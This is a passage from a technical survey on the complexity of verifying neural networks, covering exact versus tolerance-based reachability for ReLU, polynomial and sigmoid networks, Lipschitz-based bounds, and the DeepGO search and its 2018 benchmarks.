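- y = tanh(x) becomes (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)y = eˣ − e⁻ˣ.
- y = NLReLU(x) becomes eʸ = z + 1, where z = ReLU(x).
- y = ReLU(x) becomes "y = x and x > 0, or y = 0 and x ≤ 0".

The algorithm can then decide whether the resulting statement is true. Isac and colleagues say this direction resembles an earlier technique by Ivanov and colleagues.

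For the other direction, we assume that we can verify every network and try to decide every statement with exp. There are two obstacles. A network question is only about whether a suitable input exists, while a general statement can mix "for all" and "there exists". Also, a network can multiply a value by a fixed weight but not by another value.

To get around the first obstacle, Isac and colleagues use work by the logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie on the restricted exponential function

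e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)),

whose values lie between 1 and e. Macintyre and Wilkie proved two things about statements that use e(x) instead of exp. An algorithm can turn every such statement into an equivalent one of the form "there exist numbers such that ...". And if these statements are decidable, so are the statements with the full exponential function. For the full exponential function, equivalent statements of the "there exist" form are also known to exist, but Isac and colleagues know of no method for finding them.

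It remains to express multiplication and e(x) by network conditions. The key is the logarithm. A network can invert its activations by taking a as an input and requiring σ(a) = x, which forces a = σ⁻¹(x). For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x).

Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third cancels everything except ln x:

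σ⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x.

At x = 1/2, for instance, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which sum to −0.6931, or ln(1/2). For x > 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x, and ln 1 = 0. So conditions on a network can define the logarithm of every positive number.

Multiplication follows because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b. Isac and colleagues treat negative factors and zero as separate cases. To express y = e(x), they introduce b = x² and a = ln y and require a(b + 1) = 1. This gives ln y = 1/(1 + x²), which matches the definition of e(x). Replacing every product and every e(x) in this way turns a statement of Macintyre and Wilkie's kind into a question about a network, which the verification algorithm answers.

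### Doing without the third activation

Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, so it adds nothing new. NLReLU is less common than the others, but the proof depends on it. Every inverse sigmoid is a difference of two logarithms, so any sum of inverse sigmoids has as many logarithms with a minus sign as with a plus sign. The formula for ln x has one extra logarithm with a plus sign, which NLReLU supplies as ln(1 + x). Isac and colleagues planned to remove NLReLU by combining decision procedures for two theories.

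There is a more direct way, because multiplication doesn't require the logarithm itself. Differences of logarithms are enough. For any fraction k > 0 and any bound B, inverse sigmoids give

ln u − ln(u + k) = σ⁻¹(u/B) − σ⁻¹((u + k)/(B + k))

for all u between 0 and B. Now compare the products x(x + 3) = x² + 3x and (x + 1)(x + 2) = x² + 3x + 2. They differ by exactly 2. With y = x² + 3x, we therefore have

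ln y − ln(y + 2) = (ln x − ln(x + 1)) − (ln(x + 2) − ln(x + 3))

for every x > 0. For x = 1, y is 4 and both sides are ln(2/3). The left side increases with y, so only one y satisfies the equation. A network with sigmoid nodes can thus force y to equal x² + 3x, and y − 3x is x². Shifting the variable covers any bounded interval. Squares give products as before, and products give the exponential function on bounded intervals, because w = eᶻ is the only solution of w(1 − σ(z)) = σ(z).

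The variables in Macintyre and Wilkie's statements are unbounded, but we can write each one as v = p/q with p² + q² = 1 and q > 0. Then p and q lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying out the denominators turns sums, products and comparisons of such variables into conditions on bounded products, and e(v) becomes exp(q²), which is also bounded.

The definition of reachability requires the input set to be a closed box, so we replace every strict condition f > 0, including q > 0, by f ≥ 1/n and try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the statement is true, the reachability algorithm returns yes for some n. If it is false, its negation is true and also has an equivalent "there exist" statement, so running the search on the statement and its negation in parallel always ends. An algorithm for exact reachability in networks with only ReLU and sigmoid nodes would therefore settle Tarski's problem, and the equivalence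 doesn't depend on NLReLU.

The same product construction shows that the exact question is ∃R-hard for these networks. The hard problem used for polynomial activations contains only conditions of the form a + b = c and ab = 1, with variables between 1/2 and 2.

### Schanuel's conjecture and networks with one hidden layer

Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns n complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ such that no sum of them with rational coefficients, not all 0, equals 0. It states that some n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are not linked by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. For example, it implies that no such equation links e and π.

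As of May 2026, statements with exp were "only known to be decidable subject to Schanuel's conjecture" (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026, *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*). Statements with sine instead are undecidable even with only one variable.

A network with two sigmoid layers shows why the conjecture matters. Suppose an algorithm has to compare σ(σ(1)), about 0.675, with a + bσ(1) for two given fractions a and b. Computing enough digits will show which number is larger if they differ, but the computation would never end if they were equal. Schanuel's conjecture implies that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates e and e^σ(1), so the two numbers can't be equal and the computation will end. Equality does occur in more complicated comparisons, but the conjecture roughly implies that it always has an algebraic reason, which a systematic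 search will find.

With one hidden layer of sigmoid nodes, no conjecture is necessary. Isac and colleagues credit Ivanov and colleagues with proving that verification is decidable in this case. The idea is that substituting z = eˣ can remove the exponential function. Consider

N(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x)

for x between 0 and 2, with t = 0.15. With z = eˣ, the output becomes

z²/(z² + 1) − z/(z + 1) = z(z − 1)/((z² + 1)(z + 1)).

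The question is now whether some z between 1 and e² satisfies z(z − 1) ≥ 0.15(z² + 1)(z + 1). It does, because z = 3 makes both sides 6. The corresponding input is x = ln 3, where the two sigmoids are exactly 9/10 and 3/4. The exponential function now appears only in the constant e², which causes no difficulty. No nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients has e as a root, so an algorithm can always find the sign of a polynomial expression in e by computing digits. With several inputs, each gets its own z, and fractional weights can be handled by using a root such as z = e^(x/d) for a suitable whole number d.

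This method fails when there is a second sigmoid layer. The nodes in that layer apply the exponential function to a fraction like the one above, and no single substitution turns both layers into polynomials.

### Instances that touch the threshold

For any activation that a computer can approximate, an algorithm can answer the exact question by computing the largest output M more and more precisely, unless M equals the threshold t, in which case the algorithm never stops. Therefore, only instances with M = t can make the question undecidable.

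A simple example is N(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x), which is 1 for every x. With t = 1, computing M to 50 digits shows only that M lies within 10⁻⁵⁰ of 1. A program could have a rule for this identity, but an exact algorithm would need to recognise every such coincidence in networks of any depth.

The hardness proofs all encode equations in instances where the answer is yes only if the output reaches exactly 0. To test an equation f = 0, the network outputs something like −|f|, which is never positive. With tolerance ε, the algorithm only has to determine whether |f| can get below roughly ε. Many equations without a solution still have inputs where |f| is that small, so the encoding no longer works unless the network can magnify the error, as a deep polynomial network can.

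For a given network and input set, the computation never ends only if t = M. If M is irrational, as it is for the toy network on the unit cube, where M = 4σ(1), computing digits settles the exact question for every rational t. A threshold chosen by an engineer, such as 0.75, is unlikely to equal M exactly. Ties are more likely when a specification contains an equation or when a network has some symmetry.

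Even without ties, the algorithm has no known time limit for sigmoid networks. If we could compute in advance how long it runs whenever M ≠ t, we could run it for that long and conclude that M = t if it hadn't stopped, which would make the exact question decidable.

Ties can affect even the evaluation of a single input. Wurm observes that it may be impossible to tell which of two outputs of a sigmoidal network is larger. This matters when relating two definitions of local robustness. One requires every nearby image to have a given label j, and the other requires all nearby images to have the same label, whatever it is. For a ReLU network, we can evaluate the original image to find j and then check the first definition. For a sigmoid network, finding j may require an exact comparison that nobody knows how to make.

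Gallego-Hernández and colleagues built a solver that shows the practical effect of a tolerance. It handles formulas with sine and exponential functions and offers two modes. With a fixed tolerance δ, it can answer "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable". The third answer means that it has found values for which it couldn't disprove some of the conditions at the precision belonging to δ. Each such check is guaranteed to finish, so the solver can't get stuck on a tie. In the other mode, the solver may give only the first two answers. When it meets a doubtful case, it reduces δ and starts the search again, keeping the facts it has derived. If the only solutions are ties that it can't verify, this may go on forever. (The overall search is incomplete in both modes, since the formulas may have unbounded variables.)

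### What "harder" means

A tolerance affects the three families differently. In the table, p is a number that grows at most polynomially with the length of the instance, and the sigmoid networks may also contain ReLU nodes.

| Activation | Smallest possible distance between M and t if M ≠ t | Exact question | With a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | at least 2⁻ᵖ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
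| Non-linear polynomial | at least 2^(−2ᵖ) | ∃R-complete | in NP for a fixed number of layers, ∃R-hard for unlimited depth |
| Sigmoid, tanh | a computable limit would settle Tarski's problem | ∃R-hard, decidable if and only if Tarski's answer is yes | NP-complete |

For polynomial activations, the exact question is only conjectured to be harder than NP-complete problems, because nobody has proved that NP and ∃R are different. If they are equal, the exact question for polynomial networks is NP-complete too. The main evidence that they differ is that nobody has found short certificates for any ∃R-complete problem, although these problems come from many areas of mathematics.

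For sigmoid and tanh, the outcome depends on Tarski's problem. If the answer is no, the exact question is provably harder than the tolerant one, because no algorithm solves it, while exponential-time algorithms solve the tolerant one. If the answer is yes, an exact algorithm exists, but its speed would still be unknown. The exact question could take much longer to solve than any ∃R problem, or it could be no harder than ∃R. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would therefore settle whether exact verification of sigmoid networks is possible in principle, but not how long it would take.

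## How the size of the tolerance changes the difficulty

Wurm's counting network N can output m if a formula with m clauses is satisfiable, but at most m − 1 if it is unsatisfiable, so approximate reachability is NP-hard for every ε < 1. This threshold of 1 depends on how the network scales its output, so we have to define a large tolerance before we can determine whether it makes the problem easier.

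### Rescaling the output

Multiplying the last layer, the threshold and the tolerance by the same positive number c doesn't change any answer. With c = 1,000, the gap in Wurm's network grows from 1 to 1,000, and a tolerance of 999 is as hard as 0.999 was. This scaling adds only about ten bits to each number in the last layer, and even c = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ adds only about a thousand. So the problem stays NP-hard for any fixed tolerance ε, however large.

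### Tolerance as a share of the output range

If all outputs are known to lie in an interval of length R, a tolerance ε of R or more makes the question trivial. If t is above the interval, the answer is no. Otherwise t − ε is at or below the interval's lower end, so M is at least t − ε and "yes" is correct.

The problem remains NP-hard for any tolerance ε below 1, because the gap of ReLU(N − (m − 1)) is as wide as its output range. With t = 1, an algorithm that works for ε = 0.999 would decide 3-SAT. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' dichotomy for estimating both ends of the range. An error of δ in the estimated maximum gives a threshold tolerance of 2δ, so their cut-off at δ = 1/2 corresponds to ε = 1.

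Estimating the maximum up to a factor, for instance with a value between 1% and 100% of the true maximum, is also NP-hard. For the same network, such an estimate would be positive if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not, so computing it would decide satisfiability. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

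### Tolerance relative to the Lipschitz constant

The outputs of these networks can be steep, and it seems plausible that slowly changing outputs would be easier to check. We therefore compare ε with the Lipschitz constant K, again measuring the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any coordinate. We derive the bounds below from the constructions already described rather than quoting them from a paper.

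For Wurm's network on the unit cube, K is at most 6m:

1. The value of a literal depends on one input and has slope at most 2.
2. The sum of three literals changes by at most 6 per unit of distance.
3. Limiting this sum to values between 0 and 1 doesn't make it steeper.
4. The output adds up m clauses, so it changes by at most 6m per unit of distance.

The network N/(6m) therefore has K = 1. But its gap is only 1/(6m), which falls below 0.01 once the formula has 17 clauses. This gap isn't enough to prove hardness for a fixed ε.

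Johan Håstad's theorem on Max-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, gives a larger gap. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the following form of it: for every η > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than (7/8 + η)m of the m clauses. The fraction 7/8 can't be any lower, because a random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. It therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so some assignment satisfies at least that many. The formula made of all eight possible clauses on three variables meets this bound exactly, since every assignment satisfies seven of them.

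The output of Wurm's network never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. The largest output of N/(6m) is therefore 1/6 for a satisfiable formula, and at most 7/48 + η/6 for a formula in which at most a fraction 7/8 + η of the clauses can be satisfied together. The gap is at least 1/48 − η/6, which no longer depends on m. Approximate reachability is thus NP-hard for every fixed ε < 1/48, even if K = 1. For ε = 0.02, for example, η = 0.004 keeps the gap above ε.

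The same steps work for the network with two sigmoid layers and the factor 20. Each clause has slope at most 3 × 5 × 5 = 75, so we divide the output by 75m. A satisfied clause contributes at least 0.9999 before the division and a false one at most 0.0001, so the gap after the division is slightly less than 1/600. The problem is therefore NP-hard for sigmoid networks with K = 1 at every fixed ε below 1/700. The factor 20 no longer has to grow with the formula, because the total gap before the division grows in proportion to m.

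The limit of 1/48 can't be raised above 1/2, because the problem is easy for ε ≥ K/2. We evaluate N at the centre c of the cube and answer yes if N(c) ≥ t − ε, and no otherwise. If we answer yes, M is at least t − ε. If we answer no, the bound M ≤ N(c) + K/2 implies that M is less than t − ε + K/2, which is at most t.

A different network shows that 1/2 is the exact limit. Give the literal Xᵢ the value xᵢ − 1/2 and the literal ¬Xᵢ the value 1/2 − xᵢ. Then let

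G(x) = the minimum over all clauses of the largest literal value in the clause.

ReLU nodes can compute G with the formulas for maximum and minimum given earlier. Between two inputs, each literal's value changes by at most the distance between them, and taking maxima and minima doesn't increase the change, so K = 1. At a satisfying assignment, every clause contains a literal with value 1/2, so G reaches 1/2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding any input x gives an assignment that makes some clause false. All three literals in that clause have values of at most 0 at x, so G(x) ≤ 0.

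With t = 1/2, this gives NP-hardness for every fixed ε < 1/2 without using Håstad's theorem. One evaluation is enough when ε = K/2, but the problem remains NP-hard when ε = cK for any fixed fraction c < 1/2. For the eight-clause formula, G is −1/2 at every corner and reaches its maximum, 0, at the centre. If we delete the clause that is false at (1, 1, 1), G rises to 1/2 at that corner.

Wurm's network is still useful because it has only two hidden layers, whereas computing the minimum of m clauses in pairs takes about log₂ m. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers would also give a bound for G that grows with m, although G's true constant is 1. For Wurm's network, this product is 12m once the nodes that are always 0 on the cube are removed. The problem therefore stays NP-hard for ε below 1/96 of this product, which a verifier can easily compute.

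Froese and colleagues prove that computing the true constant is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two. A verifier can use any valid upper bound on the constant in the test at the centre, but with a loose bound the test applies to fewer tolerances.

If X is a cube of side s instead of 1, the limit is Ks/2, so a small input region helps only if the product Ks is small. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, a 2024 paper, proves that exact verification with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for any fixed input region that contains an open set. Shrinking the region doesn't avoid this hardness, because a network can become steeper by the same factor.

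The test at the centre is rarely useful in practice. The toy network has K = 4 on the unit cube, so the test needs a tolerance of 2, which is larger than the whole output range. With K = 10⁶, the tolerance would have to be 500,000.

### A fixed number of inputs

With d inputs, we can apply the same test to many small cubes. We cut each side of the unit cube into K/(2ε) pieces, rounded up, and evaluate the network at the centre of each small cube. If some value is at least t − ε, the answer is yes. Otherwise every output is below t, and the answer is no.

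For K/ε = 100, this takes 50 evaluations for one input, 2,500 for two, about 310 million for five, and about 10¹³³² for an image with 784 pixels. If d is fixed and K/ε grows at most polynomially with the length of the instance, the number of evaluations also grows at most polynomially.

Both conditions are necessary unless P = NP. For G, the number of inputs grows with the formula, and the problem is NP-hard even when K/ε is as small as 2.1. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that a small number of inputs isn't enough either, using a network with one input between 0 and 1 and four ReLU nodes per layer. The network's smallest output is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 if it isn't.

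The single input x stores a whole assignment in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network reads the digits again for every clause and counts the clauses that the assignment violates. An error term detects forbidden digits, like the alarm in the Turing machine simulation. The idea behind it is to apply the following function n times:

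F(x) = 4x − 1 if 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2

F(x) = 4x − 3 if x ≥ 3/4

F(x) = 1 otherwise

Each application removes one valid digit or, if the digit is forbidden, sends the value to 1, where it stays. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly for the 2ⁿ numbers that encode an assignment.

A ReLU network can't compute F exactly, because F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump by a steep ramp of width

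w = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2).

For the eight-clause formula with three variables, w is 4⁻¹²⁸, a number that takes fewer than 300 bits to write. The ramps create some false zeros, but each lies within w of a number that encodes only the beginning of an assignment. The network fills in the missing digits with 1s. Since w is so small, the count of violated clauses at the false zero differs by at most 1/16 from the count for the completed assignment. For an unsatisfiable formula, it is therefore at least 15/16. Their alarm in *Iterated Narrow Networks* has no such lower bound. (One step of the new proof allows a growth factor of 16 per digit where the calculation gives 32, but the final bound still holds if mn is at least 2.)

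This construction makes K exponential in n, because just to the right of every number that encodes an assignment, the error term rises with slope 4ⁿ while the count stays constant. For a hundred variables, K is at least 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and with ε = 1/4 the search by cells would take more than 10⁶⁰ evaluations. A larger tolerance doesn't make the problem easier unless it covers the whole output range. If N is the narrow network, then 2ReLU(1/2 − N) has outputs between 0 and 1, and its largest output is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't.

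With one node per layer, the problem is in P even without a tolerance. The output of such a network is monotonic in its single input, so the largest output is at one end of the input interval. For two or three nodes per layer and arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, the complexity is unknown.

The narrow network also needs many layers, roughly in proportion to mn. If both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, exact reachability for ReLU networks is in P, whatever the size of K. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the regions on which the network is affine and solves a linear program on each. In a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 nodes each, the first layer cuts the plane along 50 lines into at most 1,276 regions. The second layer can cut each of these into at most 1,276 smaller regions, so the algorithm solves at most about 1.6 million linear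 programs. With d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n nodes each, the running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the instance.

The number of inputs, d, appears in the exponent here, as it does in the search by cells. A better algorithm would take time f(d) times a polynomial that doesn't depend on d, where f may grow quickly. Problems with such an algorithm are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a positive output is W[1]-hard in d, so it has no such algorithm unless a large class of other problems does too.

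The proof by Froese and colleagues also covers a tolerance. It reduces from the problem of finding k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other in a graph with k colours. The network has one input per colour, and its value selects a vertex of that colour by number. With one hidden layer, each ReLU node receives only a weighted sum of the inputs, so the sum of two vertex numbers has to identify the pair. Froese and colleagues therefore choose numbers such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, whose pairwise sums are all different. The largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k vertices exist, and at least 1 lower otherwise. For three colours, it is 6 if they exist and at most 5 if they don't. Approximate reachability is therefore W[1]-hard in d for every ε < 1.

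### Shallow networks with small weights

A relaxation replaces the network with a simpler problem whose maximum U is never below M. If U also never exceeded M + ε for networks with one hidden layer and a moderate K, answering yes exactly when U ≥ t would solve approximate reachability for those networks.

For small ε, no polynomial-time relaxation can guarantee this on the unit cube unless P = NP. To see why, take Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer and give each variable a weight Bᵢ, the number of clauses in which it occurs:

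N(x) = Σᵢ Bᵢ|xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ_C ReLU(1 − s_C).

If every clause has three different variables, the weights add up to 3m, and a satisfiable formula gives a largest output of 3m/2. For any input, let dᵢ again be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. These distances lower the first sum by ΣBᵢdᵢ. They can also reduce the amount a false clause subtracts, by at most dᵢ for each of its variables. Over all clauses, this reduction totals at most ΣBᵢdᵢ, so the output is at most 3m/2 minus the number of clauses that are false at the rounded input.

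Both sums have slope at most 3m, so K is at most 6m, and Håstad's theorem again gives a gap of nearly K/48. So when K = 1, the problem is NP-hard for every fixed ε below 1/48, even with one hidden layer.

Positive results need different assumptions. Many of them use semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming in which the unknowns form a matrix without negative eigenvalues. The 2018 paper *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* uses it to bound how steep a network with one hidden layer can be. The bound lets the slope of every node vary between 0 and 1, which leads to an optimisation problem similar to MAXCUT, the problem of splitting a graph into two parts so that as many edges as possible join them. Grothendieck's inequality implies that the optimum of the semidefinite relaxation is less than 1.79 times the true maximum. This gives a valid K, but combining it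 with one evaluation at the centre still requires a tolerance of K/2.

The 2021 paper *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* bounds the error of a relaxation for one hidden ReLU layer more directly. The bound depends on the norms of the weight rows and on the distance between the relaxation's best input and the true best input. That distance can be as large as the input region, so in the worst case the bound again has the form "steepness times width".

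The error can be much smaller when the activations are smooth and the box is small. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) approximates a network with one hidden layer by a quadratic function and then applies a semidefinite relaxation. Its guarantee requires a bounded third derivative, which the sigmoid has and ReLU doesn't.

Suppose 50 sigmoid nodes have output weights of 1 or −1, and each node's input stays within 0.1 of its value at the centre of the box. The output then differs from its value at the centre by at most 50 × 0.1/4 = 1.25. The second derivative of the sigmoid is at most 0.0963 in absolute value, so a linear approximation of the output has an error of at most 0.0241. A quadratic approximation has an error of at most 0.0011, but maximising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general, so a relaxation is needed.

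The linear approximation is already useful because we can easily find its maximum by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its upper bound and the others to their lower bounds. This solves approximate reachability for ε = 0.05, while the test at the centre needs ε = 1.25. Halving the width of the box divides the error of the linear approximation by four, but it only halves the tolerance needed for the test at the centre.

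The shape of the input region also matters. In some robustness questions, the region is a ball containing all inputs within a Euclidean distance ρ of an image. Bound propagation, a method that computes bounds layer by layer, first encloses the ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre, where n is the number of coordinates. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids this step by using a semidefinite relaxation. For example, −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has a minimum of −2 on the square around the unit disc but −√2 on the disc itself. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at 0, the relaxation gives the best possible linear bound and improves on bound propagation by at most a factor of √n, which is 28 for 784 coordinates. This result doesn't limit the error for a whole network.

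For a ball and one hidden layer, a sampling argument does give such a limit. Let

N(x) = Σᵢ vᵢReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

on a ball of radius 1 around 0, and let A be the sum of |vᵢ| times the Euclidean length of the vector (wᵢ, bᵢ). We draw k hidden nodes at random, with probabilities proportional to their shares of A, and average their rescaled outputs. By a standard bound from learning theory, the average is then likely to be within a constant times A/√k of N on the whole ball at once. So a number of nodes proportional to (A/ε)² is enough, however many inputs and nodes the original network has.

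The sampled network has at most 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive nodes, and fixing any one of them leaves a convex problem. For a fixed ratio A/ε, a randomised algorithm therefore solves approximate reachability in polynomial time. The running time is still far too long for practical use, because even A/ε = 10 requires at least a hundred nodes and up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The algorithm doesn't contradict the hardness result, because on a cube the number of sampled nodes may have to grow with the number of inputs.

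### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't show how much more than polynomial time the problem requires. To get a stronger lower bound, Froese and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Under this assumption, they showed that for a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. They used this to argue that the n^((ℓ−1)d) algorithm is essentially optimal.

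OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that week on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments and a proof formalised in the proof assistant Lean. Lower bounds that rely on ETH have therefore lost their support, including the claim that listing all affine regions is essentially optimal. A faster algorithm may exist, but the refutations don't provide one. Translating a general network into a 3-SAT formula requires variables for the intermediate steps of its evaluation, so an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) time in the number of variables isn't necessarily fast in the number of network inputs.

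If ETH is false, the NP-completeness results still hold, because they rely only on polynomial-time reductions. For example, an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n/log n) would refute ETH, but that time still grows faster than any polynomial. The limit of K/48 also holds, because Håstad's theorem is an NP-hardness result.

The W[1]-hardness proofs also remain valid, but it is less certain what they imply. ETH implies that W[1]-hard problems aren't fixed-parameter tractable. The refutation of ETH removes this argument, but it doesn't show that these problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

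There is no practical effect on verification either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that even the faster of the two versions of its algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Hard and easy regimes

In the table, X is the unit cube unless the first column gives another region, and "polynomial" refers to the running time.

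| Setting | Tolerance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the size of the outputs | any fixed ε | NP-complete |
| Outputs in a known interval of length R | any fixed fraction of R below 1 | NP-complete |
| Outputs in a known interval of length R | ε ≥ R | trivial |
| ReLU network with constant K | any fixed fraction of K below 1/2 | NP-complete |
| Any network with a known constant K | ε ≥ K/2 | one evaluation |
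| One hidden ReLU layer with constant K | any fixed fraction of K below 1/48 | NP-complete |
| Two hidden sigmoid layers with constant K | any fixed fraction of K below 1/700 | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of inputs | K/ε polynomially bounded | polynomial |
| One input, four ReLU nodes per layer, exponential K | any fixed fraction of the output range below 1 | NP-complete |
| One input, one ReLU node per layer | any, including 0 | polynomial |
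| ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs and layers | any, including 0 | polynomial |
| One hidden sigmoid layer on a small box | at least twice the error of the linear approximation | polynomial |
| One hidden ReLU layer on a Euclidean ball of radius 1 | A/ε fixed | polynomial, with a randomised algorithm |

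## Algorithms whose cost depends on the tolerance

Reachability is NP-hard, but verification tools solve many instances in practice. The effect of ε on their running time depends on the method. A search that uses only the Lipschitz constant K needs many more network evaluations as ε shrinks, while a search that uses the network's weights can sometimes work without a tolerance.

### Lipschitz search with one input

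DeepGO, which Ruan and colleagues built in 2018, needs only K and the ability to run the network. They describe a search for the smallest output, which we reverse here to find the largest.

Suppose we have evaluated N at two neighbouring points a < b. Moving right from a, the output can rise by at most K per unit of distance, and the same holds moving left from b. The two lines with these slopes meet in a peak:

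position = (a + b)/2 + (N(b) − N(a))/(2K)

height = (N(a) + N(b))/2 + K(b − a)/2

No output between a and b is higher than this peak. Over all evaluated points, the lines form a sawtooth that lies above the graph of N. The search has four steps:

1. Evaluate N at both ends of the interval.
2. Find the highest peak and evaluate N at its position.
3. Replace this peak by two new ones, each halfway in height between the old peak and the new value.
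4. Stop if the highest peak is at most ε above the largest value found so far. Otherwise return to step 2.

For example, if we fix x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0 in the toy network, the output is 4σ(1 − 2x₂). With K = 4 and ε = 0.01, the search goes as follows. From the second row on, two peaks are tied for highest, so each later row shows two evaluations.

| Evaluations so far | New values of x₂ | Outputs there | Highest peak |
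|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 2.924 and 1.076 | 4.000 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 2.454 | 3.227 |
| 5 | 0.076 and 0.462 | 2.801 and 2.076 | 3.014 |
| 7 | 0.022 and 0.129 | 2.889 and 2.710 | 2.951 |
| 9 | 0.007 and 0.038 | 2.914 and 2.863 | 2.932 |

The search stops after nine evaluations, since the maximum must lie between 2.924 and 2.932. It needs so few because it can ignore most of the interval. After five evaluations, all peaks to the right of 0.269 are at 2.651, below the best value found.

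With x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 2 for every x₂, so no part of the interval looks worse than any other. The same search then takes 257 evaluations, close to the worst-case number, which is proportional to K/ε.

A threshold question can end the search earlier. The answer is no once every peak is below t, and yes once some output is at least t − ε. In the table, the search takes seven evaluations for t = 3, but only one, at x₂ = 0, for t = 2.93 with ε = 0.01.

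### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The search is only as reliable as its K. Since the product of the layers' constants is often very large, DeepGO instead estimates K as the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points, multiplied by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the points fill the interval, but the search may stop long before that. Take

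N(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|

on the interval from 0 to 1. The output is 0 at both ends, so a search that starts there estimates a slope of 0, stops at once and reports a maximum of 0. The true maximum is 1, at x = 1/2.

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor called DeepAgn. It corrects the one-sided definition from 2018 and extends the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences. DeepAgn uses the same estimate of K and is widely applicable because it needs only the network's output confidences. However, its error guarantee holds only if the estimate of K is large enough, which no finite number of outputs can prove.

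### Several inputs

With several inputs, DeepGO nests one search per input. Its designers overlooked this nesting when they argued that the problem is in NP. Ruan and colleagues prove that the errors from the nested levels add up. To keep the total error below ε with n inputs, each level can therefore use a tolerance of only ε/n, and the whole search can take about (nK/ε)ⁿ evaluations.

Exhaustive grid search, the search by cells from the previous section, takes only about (K/2ε)ⁿ evaluations. For a constant function of two inputs with K = 4 and ε = 0.01, that is 40,000, while the nested search takes 513² = 263,169. The nested search takes fewer evaluations only if it can skip large parts of the input region.

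No method that only evaluates the network can improve on the grid in the worst case. Suppose every evaluation has returned 0. The function could be 0 everywhere, in which case the correct answer is no, or it could have a single spike of height t, slightly above ε, in which case the correct answer is yes. With Lipschitz constant K, the spike can fit inside a cube of side 2t/K. Ruling out every possible spike therefore takes at least (K/2t)ⁿ evaluations, which is almost (K/2ε)ⁿ.

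### The 2018 experiments

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two tools for ReLU networks, Reluplex and SHERLOCK. Reluplex is the solver that Katz and colleagues had used on ACAS Xu. SHERLOCK combines gradient descent with mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear programming where some unknowns must be whole numbers. All networks had two inputs, each between 0 and 10, and ε was 0.01.

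| Hidden layers | Neurons | DeepGO | SHERLOCK | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 1 | 200 | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 1 | 500 | 6.8 s | 17.8 s | timeout |
| 1 | 500 | 5.3 s | 7.6 s | timeout |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 s | 7 min 58 s | timeout |
| 6 | 250 | 15.1 s | 9 min 48 s | timeout |

These times are only roughly comparable. Ruan and colleagues trained their own networks on the same data and copied the other tools' times from an earlier paper, so the networks were probably not identical. The other tools also had better hardware, running on a 23-core workstation while DeepGO ran on a laptop.

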